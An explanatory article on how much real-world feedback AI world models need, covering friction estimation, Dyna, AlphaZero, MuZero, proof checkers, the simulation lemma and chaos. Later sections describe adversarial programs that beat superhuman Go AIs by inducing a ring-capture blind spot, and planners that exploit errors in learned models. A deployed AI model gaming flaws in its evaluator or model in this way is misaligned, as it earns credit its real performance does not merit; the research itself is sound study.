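# Correcting an AI system's world model: how much real-world feedback is needed, and what simulation can replace

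## What is a world model, and what can correct it?

A world model is anything an AI system uses to predict the results of its actions. Newton's equations and a neural network trained on video both count. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter from the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from the results of their actions), gives a similarly broad definition of a model. But Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that planning researchers often reserve the term for a learned function that gives the next state and the reward, while others mean a general-purpose simulator that can also answer what-if questions.

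Outside games with fixed rules, a world model is always partly wrong. Engineers correct it with real-world feedback, meaning observations from the actual system rather than from a model of it. Collecting this feedback takes time and money and sometimes breaks things, while practice inside a model requires only computing. How far such practice can replace real-world feedback matters for robotics, self-driving cars and laboratory science. It also matters for a dispute over whether the need for real data would slow down AI systems far more capable than today's.

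A robot arm has to shove a box across a floor so that the box stops at a line half a meter away, but the robot does not know how slippery the floor is. The robot and its software are together called the agent. The state is a description of the situation that is detailed enough to predict what happens next, here the box's position and speed. An action is a shove at a chosen speed, and the reward is a number that scores the result, such as the negative of the box's distance from the line. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose a shove.

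The robot's world model can be very small. *PhyPush* (2026), a paper on estimating the physical properties of objects by pushing them, defines the coefficient of kinetic friction, μ, as the friction force between two surfaces divided by the force pressing them together while the object moves. A box that leaves the gripper at speed *v* then slides a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The box's mass cancels out. For the general case Zidan and colleagues write a probability distribution, $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$: given the present state and action, how likely is each next state, observation and reward? The θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The box model has one of them, μ.

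A world model becomes a simulator when someone runs it as a practice environment. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a simulator as a program that runs through a system's probabilistic behavior and leaves a trace that can serve as training data. A rollout is the sequence of states the program produces by feeding each predicted state back in to get the next one. Planning is any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, and the planning horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead. For a single shove, the horizon is one, and planning means solving the equation above for *v*.

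### The correction loop, with numbers

Suppose the robot starts from the guess that μ is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so μ could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. (*Hybrid control trajectory optimization under uncertainty* (2017) gave the unknown friction parameters in its box-pushing task the same initial spread.) For the box to stop at 50 cm, the equation gives a release speed of 1.98 m/s. The robot shoves the box, which stops at 33 cm instead of the predicted 50 cm.

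The comparison gives an error of 17 cm. It also gives something more useful, because at that speed a slide of 33 cm implies a friction of 0.60. The robot should not simply adopt 0.60, since cameras and motors are imprecise. Say that a reading from one shove has a standard deviation of 0.10. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then weighs the old guess against the new reading according to how uncertain each one is. With bell-shaped errors it comes down to

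$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + K(\mu_{\text{reading}} - \mu_{\text{old}}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{reading}}^2}$$

Here K is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, so the estimate moves four-fifths of the way toward the reading, to 0.56. Its standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

The robot plans again with μ at 0.56, which calls for a speed of 2.34 m/s. If the floor's friction really is 0.60, the box stops at 47 cm. A second reading of 0.60 moves the estimate less (K is now 0.44), to 0.58, give or take 0.07. The third shove leaves the box at 48 cm. Most of the correction came from the first observation, which is typical when only one number is unknown and each observation gives direct evidence about it.

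Real robots do much the same. The formula is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering. *Contact-Aware Imitation Learning Through Contact Factorization* (2026) uses a one-variable Kalman filter to track friction from a fixed starting value while the robot works. When the errors are not bell-shaped, engineers can instead track many hypotheses at once. *Synchronized Online Friction Estimation and Adaptive Grasp Control for Robust Gentle Grasp* (2026) does this for a gripper. Each hypothesis is a possible value of μ, and every new force reading raises the weight of some and lowers the weight of others.

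In *PhyPush*, a neural network estimates both mass and friction from a single push, using only the arm's velocity, without a camera. One push is enough because training had already taught the network how arm motion relates to mass and friction. Any count of the real data needed for a correction must therefore account for what the system had already learned.

Planning that accounts for uncertainty also takes more computation. In *Hybrid control trajectory optimization under uncertainty*, one standard planning method took 0.86 seconds per iteration on the box task without uncertainty and 8.61 seconds when the friction parameters and the box's center of friction were unknown.

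### Dyna: practice between real steps

The box robot does very little computation between pushes. Richard Sutton's Dyna, which he described in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) and in papers from the year before, uses that time to practice in a learned model of the world. Each real step adjusts the policy directly and also updates the model. The program then takes *k* imaginary steps inside the model and learns from each of them as if it had happened.

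In the version that became the textbook one, Dyna-Q, a single formula handles both kinds of step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b) \right)$$

Q(s,a) is a running estimate of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The large bracket is an estimate based on the latest step. It adds the reward *r* to the total reward expected from the new state *s′* under the best action *b* available there, discounted a little by γ because it lies in the future. The new value of Q(s,a) is a weighted average of the old one and the bracket, and the step size α is the weight on the bracket. The formula is the same whether *s′* came from the world or from the model.

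In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested an earlier variant on a maze of six by nine squares with a reward only at the goal. Without imaginary steps in its model, the program learned slowly, because each trip through the maze added only one square to the route it knew, working backward from the goal. With 100 imaginary steps per real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. While it was still wandering on the second trip, the imaginary steps were already extending the known route back toward the start.

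Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, reports figures for this trade-off between real experience and computation in another maze. Plain Q-learning, which has no model, needed 531,000 real steps and the same number of updates to find the best policy. Dyna needed 62,000 real steps, less than an eighth as many, but it made about 3.1 million updates, nearly six times the computation.

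*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Dyna with the first explicit claim that a learned model saves real experience. It reads Sutton as saying that even an often incorrect model is useful when imaginary steps take fewer resources than real ones. Dyna works by learning repeatedly from these imaginary steps, but the repetition can also amplify the model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the model has stored one transition wrongly, the agent may reinforce a wrong value many times before the next real step can contradict it.

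### Wrong numbers, wrong equations, missing data

The robot that began with μ at 0.40 on a floor of 0.60 had a wrong parameter. Its equation would have been accurate with the right value of μ, and each shove brought the estimate closer. This is the mildest way for a model to be wrong, and sometimes it hardly matters. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) tested a pushing controller on surfaces with different friction and found no statistically significant change in how accurately the object reached its position. The error in its rotation did change, and was worse on a steel table. A poor friction estimate could therefore be good enough for pushing the box to the line but not for turning it to face the wall.

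A wrong structure, which statisticians call misspecification, is worse because more data of the same kind does not fix it. If a strip of carpet starts 30 cm out, short shoves give readings near 0.3 and long ones give readings near 0.7, so no single value of μ is right for both. The update formula will average them anyway, and its stated uncertainty will keep shrinking, because that uncertainty depends on the number of readings and not on whether they agree.

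Assumptions of this sort are common in practice. *PhyPush* assumes that an object's mass is evenly distributed, which would be false for a half-empty toolbox. Liu and David note that simulators built on idealized assumptions may ignore factors such as friction, air resistance, changes of light, noise and sensor delays. One remedy is a richer model, though it has more unknowns to estimate. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) infers maps of an object's mass and friction, where a simpler method would fit one number for each. It keeps a set of candidate maps and assigns a probability to each.

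The model's data may also lack coverage, leaving it accurate wherever the robot has pushed and little better than a guess elsewhere. If the robot has only pushed the box at the middle of one side, its data contain almost nothing about what happens at a corner, where the box spins, and more pushes at the middle would not help.

An agent tends to discover errors in its model more readily when the model is too optimistic than when it is too pessimistic, as two of Sutton's experiments show. In one, he let three versions of Dyna learn a short path, then blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer way round. The models still contained the old path, so the programs walked into the barrier. Two of the three recovered and reliably found the new route after about 800 steps. In the other experiment, he left the familiar path alone and opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one version found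 it. The other versions' models contained no shortcut, so further planning kept sending them down the old route, where they could not make the observation that would have corrected their models.

In the version that succeeded, Sutton added an exploration bonus to the reward of each action. The bonus grew with the square root of the time since the program had last tried that action in the actual maze. During the first 3,000 steps, while the maze stayed the same, the bonus slightly lowered the rate at which the program collected reward.

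### Why practice in a model adds no evidence

After its second shove, the robot estimates 0.58 for a floor whose true value is 0.60. If it then ran a million simulated shoves, added realistic noise, and fed the results into the update formula as though they were readings, the formula would return an estimate of about 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The robot would be almost certain of a wrong number, because the simulated slides were generated from its own estimate and could only reproduce it.

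Information theory has a general statement of this, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let W be the facts about the world that matter, X everything that went into the model, and Y anything that the model then generates. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the result,

$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W)$$

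and it holds whether the processing that turns X into Y is deterministic or random. Simulated data can carry at most as much information about the world as the model's ingredients did. The inequality requires that Y depend on W only by way of X. A third real shove breaks that condition, which is exactly why it can teach the robot something.

X can be very large. It includes the robot's two shoves, the engineer's equation and the opening guess, and in a good physics simulator it also includes several centuries of measurements. An agent can therefore learn a great deal that is new to it by training in a simulator somebody else built, but it cannot learn from that simulator how the real floor differs from the simulated one.

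The inequality also does not account for how much of X the agent has used. In the maze example, a few real trips already contained enough information to work out a route, but the program without practice had not worked it out. Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard theory misses this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who has every consequence of the data at once. Real learners have to compute those consequences, and they can learn something new by doing so. Self-play, in which a program trains against itself, depends on this kind of learning.

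Their experiment with cellular automata used no data from the outside world. In these automata, a fixed rule sets the next value of each on-off cell in a row from its current value and those of its two neighbors. They ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from a random first row. One rule produced such regular patterns that the models quickly mastered them and had little to learn. On another, the models made no progress. On a third, rule 54, the models kept improving with more computing and learned a good deal of structure. The rules are all about equally short, so computing the consequences of a few facts can yield a lot to learn, or nothing, depending on the facts. However, the rules in this experiment were exact. If a robot works out the consequences of a wrong friction model just as thoroughly, it becomes skilled at moving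 boxes under friction that the real floor doesn't have.

Computation can help with correction in two more modest ways. It can reveal that a model contradicts something else the agent has on record, as when a simulated box speeds up while it slides. It can also make real observations more informative. A robot that keeps several candidate models, like the one in *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, can simulate possible pushes under each model and choose one for which the predictions differ widely. That push will usually eliminate more candidates than a random one, but the robot still has to carry it out in the real world.

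## Why can a program master chess without data from outside?

A program that applies the rules of chess correctly is playing real chess, even in simulation, whereas a simulated shove adds no evidence about the real floor. The rules fully define the game, and the program has them from the start. It needs only computation to work out their consequences.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It began with random play and within hours had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

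### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each legal move and a value *v*, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its parameters start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs 800 simulations before each move in a training game. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the line.

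The search has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, with constants they took from AlphaZero. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + 1.25\, P(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

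Q(a) is the average value of move *a* so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The search always tries the move with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 simulations it has tried one move 80 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.5. That move scores 0.18. Another move has an average value of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2, but the search has tried it three times, so it scores 0.68 and the search tries it next.

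After 800 simulations, the share that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. The rules then supply the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate toward the game's actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities toward those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 and the search ran 480 of its 800 simulations through that move, the target probability is 0.6. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the target value is −1.

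The loop improves the network because π, which comes from looking ahead, is usually better than *p*. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and gets further. The game results in AlphaZero's loop can contradict the network's predictions because they are decided by the rules. When the robot fed simulated shoves into its own friction estimate, nothing in its loop could contradict that estimate.

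### 44 million games in nine hours

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, and AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute a move, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

At that pace, a game of 40 moves a side takes 80 minutes, and two people would need about 6,700 years to play all 44 million games without stopping. In training, AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds a move, so a game of that length lasted 3.2 seconds, and about 4,300 games had to run at once to fit into nine hours. That is close to the number of processors, 5,000, so the estimate of 40 moves a side is probably about right. AlphaZero moved 1,500 times faster than the human pace, and the rest of the speedup came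 from playing thousands of games in parallel. A robotics laboratory would need thousands of robots to gain as much from working in parallel.

Much of what humans know about chess can be worked out from the rules. During training, AlphaZero found and frequently played each of the twelve openings most popular with human players. The same method learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from 24 million games against itself, and Go from 21 million. But each game needed its own training run, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

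### What makes practice so cheap

Understanding AI's essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess has misled people about AI. It attributes the program's advantage to the game's perfect information and simple, deterministic rules, and contrasts chess with military campaigns, prototypes and new products, where people learn by trying things out. Chess has other convenient properties too, and most real tasks lack at least one of them.

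| Property | In chess | A task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The program computes the next position without error | Sliding a box over a floor of unknown friction |
| Full observation | Both players see the whole board | Planning a military campaign from incomplete reports |
| Unambiguous score | The rules settle who has won | Translating a novel |
| Free resets | A new game starts at once and costs nothing | Testing a drug on a patient |
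| Speed | A move takes 40 milliseconds | Breeding wheat, at one growing season per trial |
| An opponent the program supplies | The network plays both sides | Launching a product, where customers decide |

A chess program can play both sides, so it doesn't need outside opponents. Self-play also keeps the opponent exactly as strong as the learner, so the results keep varying as both improve. A beginner that played only Stockfish would lose every game, and it could learn little about which moves were better from a score of −1 every time.

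The physical world also follows fixed rules, the laws of physics, as one reader of the essay objected. But this supplies only the first property in the table. To practice with the laws of physics as AlphaZero practices with the rules of chess, a program would also have to know the system's exact starting state and compute what happens next faster than it happens in the real system.

### MuZero learned the rules from the game itself

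MuZero's search does not use the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state. These states need not resemble a board. In training, the model runs five moves ahead, and at each move it has to predict only the policy, the value and the reward, which are the quantities used in planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

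MuZero played every training game under the rules of chess, although people sometimes say it mastered chess without them. The real game supplied the legal moves at the start of each search and the result at the end of each game. For a chess program, the game is the real world, so MuZero had as much real-world feedback as it could use. It could do without a written model because it could observe the game itself millions of times.

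In the same paper's experiments on Atari video games, MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. A version that went back over old games to learn more from them used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and scored 731%. That is still far above human level with a hundredth of the experience, but few physical machines could run for 39 days while a beginner operated them at random.

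The learned model was also less reliable on Atari than on Go. In Go, MuZero matched the performance of AlphaZero's perfect model even when it searched a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations per move did not improve play further, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model.

### Proof checkers and software tests

Mathematics shares most of the properties in the table. Lean is a programming language for formal proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. A failed attempt uses only computing time. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that learns from these checks. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's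 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal.

A chess program gets an endless supply of positions by playing, but a prover needs problems. AlphaProof's developers obtained 80 million by automating the translation of problems into Lean (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof trains for a while on only that problem and its variants. According to the *Lectures*, Lean's checks rule out specious reasoning altogether. That is fair for the proof itself, but if the translation into Lean differs from what the mathematician meant, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

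By 2026, systems were using such checks on research mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) took two recent papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced Lean proofs of all seven target theorems. The proofs contain 258 lemmas and theorems in about 27,000 lines, with no gaps. A commercial Lean system, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours. An AI system had originally found the proof of one paper's main case, so a mechanical check was especially valuable there. *LeanMarathon* writes proofs rather than training a network, but it uses the same kind of feedback that AlphaProof trains on.

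Software tests work in a similar way. A test runs the actual program and compares its output with the right answer, so there is no gap between simulation and reality in that step. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method close to self-play, in which AI agents create bugs in real codebases and then learn to repair them, without bug reports or test suites written by people. The codebases still come from outside, so the method relies on a large amount of human work that AlphaZero did not need.

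Tests are also a worse measure of success than checkmate, apart from the question of whether a program that passes them is useful. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests need careful collection and cannot rank two attempts that both pass or both fail. To address this, it uses a second neural network to grade attempts without running them. This gives finer feedback, but the grade is a prediction and can be wrong. In the experiments, two graders that improved a finished agent's results almost equally could have very different effects when used to train an agent.

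### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Because the rules are exact, every position the program practices on could occur in a real game. But self-play covers only the positions that the program's own moves lead to. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and training can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

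The adversary loses to amateur Go players, who lose to KataGo. But it beat KataGo in 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judged much stronger than the best humans. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

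Since the simulator was exact, the repair needed no outside data about Go, only practice in the right positions. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. Within months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further. It used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

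In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's own, after more than another year of such training. The second was nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender. The third was a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defense. The table compares their results with those of Wang and colleagues for the undefended program.

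| Go program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 1 million | 82% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with practice on known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defenses clearly helped, but a program that beats professionals and still loses 42% of its games to a poor player is not safe. The transformer program was weaker, at about the level of top humans, so its 78% is not strictly comparable. Still, its result makes it unlikely that the older type of network caused the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing only against an equal copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that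 neither side uses.

Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks to practice on took 18 times as much computing as the defense did. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap completely, but nearly all the reliable attacks they found were variations on the same ring. Human players handle the variations easily once they understand the idea, while KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

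These adversaries kept to the rules of Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs in simplified poker and other small games against an opponent that could also remove some of the programs' legal moves. Choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531 states. The weakness appeared with all five learning methods in the study, and the programs did not recover with longer training.

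## How does a small model error grow in a plan?

A chess program can search many moves ahead because every position it computes is exactly right. A robot that plans 100 steps ahead with a learned model uses each slightly wrong prediction to make the next one. How much the error grows depends on the length of the plan and on how the system responds to small disturbances. The planner can make the problem worse by choosing plans that the model overrates.

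### The simulation lemma

For the effect of a plan's length, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a model can misjudge a policy. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this form:

$$|J_{M^*}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \leq \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\Big[\lVert P(\cdot|s,a) - P^*(\cdot|s,a)\rVert_1\Big]$$

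On the left, M* is the real environment and M is the model. J is the total reward that the policy π earns on average in each, so the left side is the error from using the model to evaluate the policy. The total discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1. If no reward exceeds R<sub>max</sub>, the total cannot exceed V<sub>max</sub> = R<sub>max</sub>/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

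On the right, P*(·|s,a) is the true probability of each possible next state after action *a* in state *s*, and P is the model's version. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If a box tips over with probability 0.100 and the model has 0.105, the model is off by 0.005 for tipping and by 0.005 for staying upright, so the sum is 0.01. E is the average of this error over *d*, the situations the policy meets in the real environment, with more weight on the early ones. The lemma assumes that the model's rewards are correct.

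We can prove it by imagining that the policy runs in the real environment for *t* steps and the model predicts the rest. The estimate comes entirely from the model at *t* = 0 and approaches the true value as *t* grows. Going from *t* to *t* + 1 replaces one predicted step with a real one. This changes the estimate by at most the error in that step's probabilities times V<sub>max</sub>, the most reward still at stake, discounted by γ<sup>t+1</sup>. Adding up these changes over all *t* gives the right-hand side.

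Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the one-step error is 0.01. At a discount of 0.9, V<sub>max</sub> is 10, so each step can distort the estimate by up to 0.1. Over ten effective steps, the total error is at most 1 out of a possible 10, which is still a useful guarantee. At a discount of 0.99, V<sub>max</sub> is 100, so each step can distort the estimate by up to 1, and the total error over 100 effective steps is at most 100. This guarantees nothing, because any estimate between 0 and 100 meets that bound. Making the horizon ten times longer makes the bound a hundred times larger, because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong and more reward at stake in each.

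### A tighter bound

Part of this pessimism comes from the older proof, which adds the same error at every step without limit. With a one-step error of 0.01, the model puts 0.5% of the probability in the wrong place, so after 300 steps the proof counts 150% of the probability as misplaced, which is impossible. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the smallest bound that always holds.

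Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, meaning the share of probability on which the model and the real system still agree. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 61% is left after 100 steps, and it can never fall below zero. If the rewards are exact and ε is the one-step error, the bound becomes

$$|J_{M^*}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}$$

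The table gives the results for an error of 0.01. The third column uses the formula from the previous section, and the fourth uses a version of the old lemma with more careful constants.

| Discount | Largest possible total | Simulation lemma | Same, with better constants | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

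At a discount factor of 0.9, nearly all the improvement comes from the constants. Tracking the overlap matters at long horizons, where the old bound exceeds the largest possible total.

An example shows that the bound cannot be made tighter. Suppose the real system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, such as a robot holding a cup securely. The model wrongly includes a 0.5% chance at each step that the robot drops the cup and never earns any reward again. At a discount of 0.99, this error lowers the predicted total reward by a third. Most errors do less harm than this one, which always shifts the prediction in the same direction and allows no recovery after a drop.

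The bound applies to a single policy chosen in advance. If the robot uses the model to choose a policy, its choice can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

### Why learned models do worse than the lemma suggests

In theory, methods that learn a model should suffer less from compounding errors than methods without one, or at worst equally. But learned models have a reputation for errors that compound badly, and many researchers consider methods without a model safer in this respect. Jiang suggests the theory and the reputation may differ because the usual training loss measures a different error from the one in the lemma.

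The lemma requires the model's probabilities to be close to the true ones. Maximum-likelihood training can achieve this by adjusting the model to make the observed next states as probable as possible. It works if some parameter setting makes the model match the true probabilities and if the data cover the situations the policy will reach. But most practical models output a single predicted state and are trained to reduce its distance from the observed state. Suppose the box stops at 50.0 cm and the model predicts 50.1 cm. The distance is only 0.1 cm, but each distribution puts all its probability on a different point, so they don't overlap and the error in the lemma's sense is 2, the largest possible value.

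A small error often hardly matters, because a box one millimeter from its predicted position is worth about as much to the robot. Jiang shows that training a model to minimize the distance between predicted and actual states is sound when nearby states always have similar values. This condition fails at the edge of a table, where a one-millimeter error can determine whether the box falls. A video model has a different problem when a ball may roll left or right. It can keep its squared error low by predicting a faint ball in both places, but no camera would record such a frame, and the model then has to predict the next frame from it.

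MuZero trains its model to predict only quantities such as rewards, not images, but this can fail when chance is involved. In Jiang's simplified example, an agent lands with equal probability in one of two rooms. In the first, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0; in the second, the rewards are reversed. An agent that checks which room it is in can always get 1. A wrong model with only one room, where both directions give 1/2, has an average squared error of 1/4 in predicting rewards. The true model's error averages 1/2, because half the time it samples the room that did not occur. Training therefore favors the wrong model, under which the best policy's expected reward is 1/2 instead of 1. Chess has no chance events, so MuZero did not face this problem there.

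A small experiment supports the idea that lower prediction error need not mean better plans. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a ten-meter square with twelve obstacles, four of them moving, and tested the same planner with four learned models. The most accurate model had half the squared error of the least accurate, yet their collision rates were 12% and 14%, and their rewards were statistically equivalent. The model with the second-lowest error led to the most collisions, 38%.

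### Chaos, weather forecasts and replanning

Errors in quantities such as position or temperature can grow much faster than the lemma's sum. Suppose that each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the error already present by a factor *g*:

$$e_{n+1} = g\,e_n + \epsilon$$

If each step adds a new error of 1 mm, the total error after 20 steps depends almost entirely on *g*. If *g* is 0.5, as it might be for a box sliding along a groove that straightens it, the error never exceeds 2 mm. If *g* is 1, the error reaches 20 mm. If *g* is 1.5, it reaches 6.6 meters, unless the size of the room limits it to less.

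A system is chaotic when small differences grow exponentially even though the system itself stays within limits. In the atmosphere, the best-known example, small errors in large weather patterns double in very roughly two days. At that rate, a forecast that starts 0.1 °C off is 0.4 °C off after four days and 3.2 °C off after ten. After two weeks the error would reach 12.8 °C, and the forecast is by then no better than a guess based on the season. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would gain only two days. Even perfect equations would not remove the limit, because the measurement errors would still grow.

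The simulation lemma still holds in chaotic systems, but it concerns average total reward. An estimate of next month's total rainfall may be quite good even though a forecast of rain on a particular day that month is useless. A reservoir manager who needs only the total can therefore plan further ahead than a farmer who needs a dry day for the harvest.

Weather services limit the growth by restarting the model from a corrected state several times a day. They get that state by combining new measurements with their latest forecast, much as the box robot combined its friction readings with its old estimate. Robots often use a similar method called model predictive control, in which the robot plans several steps, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. In the example with *g* at 1.5, a robot that observes its exact position after every step never has an error above 1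 mm. If it observes only every fifth step, the error reaches 13 mm.

New observations correct the robot's estimate of the current state, but they correct its model only if the robot also uses them to update the model. Suppose the box robot keeps assuming a friction of 0.40 on a floor where it is 0.60. Every shove carries the box two-thirds of the intended distance, so the first leaves it 16.7 cm short of the line, the second 5.6 cm and the third 1.9 cm. The robot gets close to the line without learning anything about friction. If the floor had been more slippery than the robot assumed and the line had been at the top of a staircase, the first shove would have sent the box down the stairs before the robot could correct the error.

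### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

When a planner compares many plans and chooses the one its model rates highest, random errors in the model tend to make it overestimate the plan it chooses. Suppose 100 plans are worth exactly the same, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is about right, but the planner chooses the highest, which is on average 2.5 too high. This overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, from 1.5 with 10 plans to 3.9 with 10,000.

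If all the plans really are equal, the robot gets a worse result than it predicted, but no other plan would have been better. Suppose, though, that it also has a plan that is better than the others by 1, and it knows that plan's value exactly from many trials. The planner will still almost always choose an unfamiliar plan that seems better by 2.5. Rerunning the unfamiliar plan in the same model would not expose the error, but a real trial could.

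*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that training pushes a policy toward actions with a high predicted reward, which tends to lead it into the model's blind spots. Researchers call this model exploitation. Similar plans share many of their errors, so 100 plans do not give 100 independent chances to be wrong. But the errors are largest where the robot has little data, and nothing keeps the search out of those areas.

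*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{M^*}(\pi) > J_{M^*}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_M(\pi') > J_M(\pi)$$

Almost every imperfect model misranks some pair of policies if the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. The proof relies on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the reward in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it are a misranked pair. If no such change exists, the model and reality must rank all policies alike. The theorem still holds when the agent considers only policies close to optimal.

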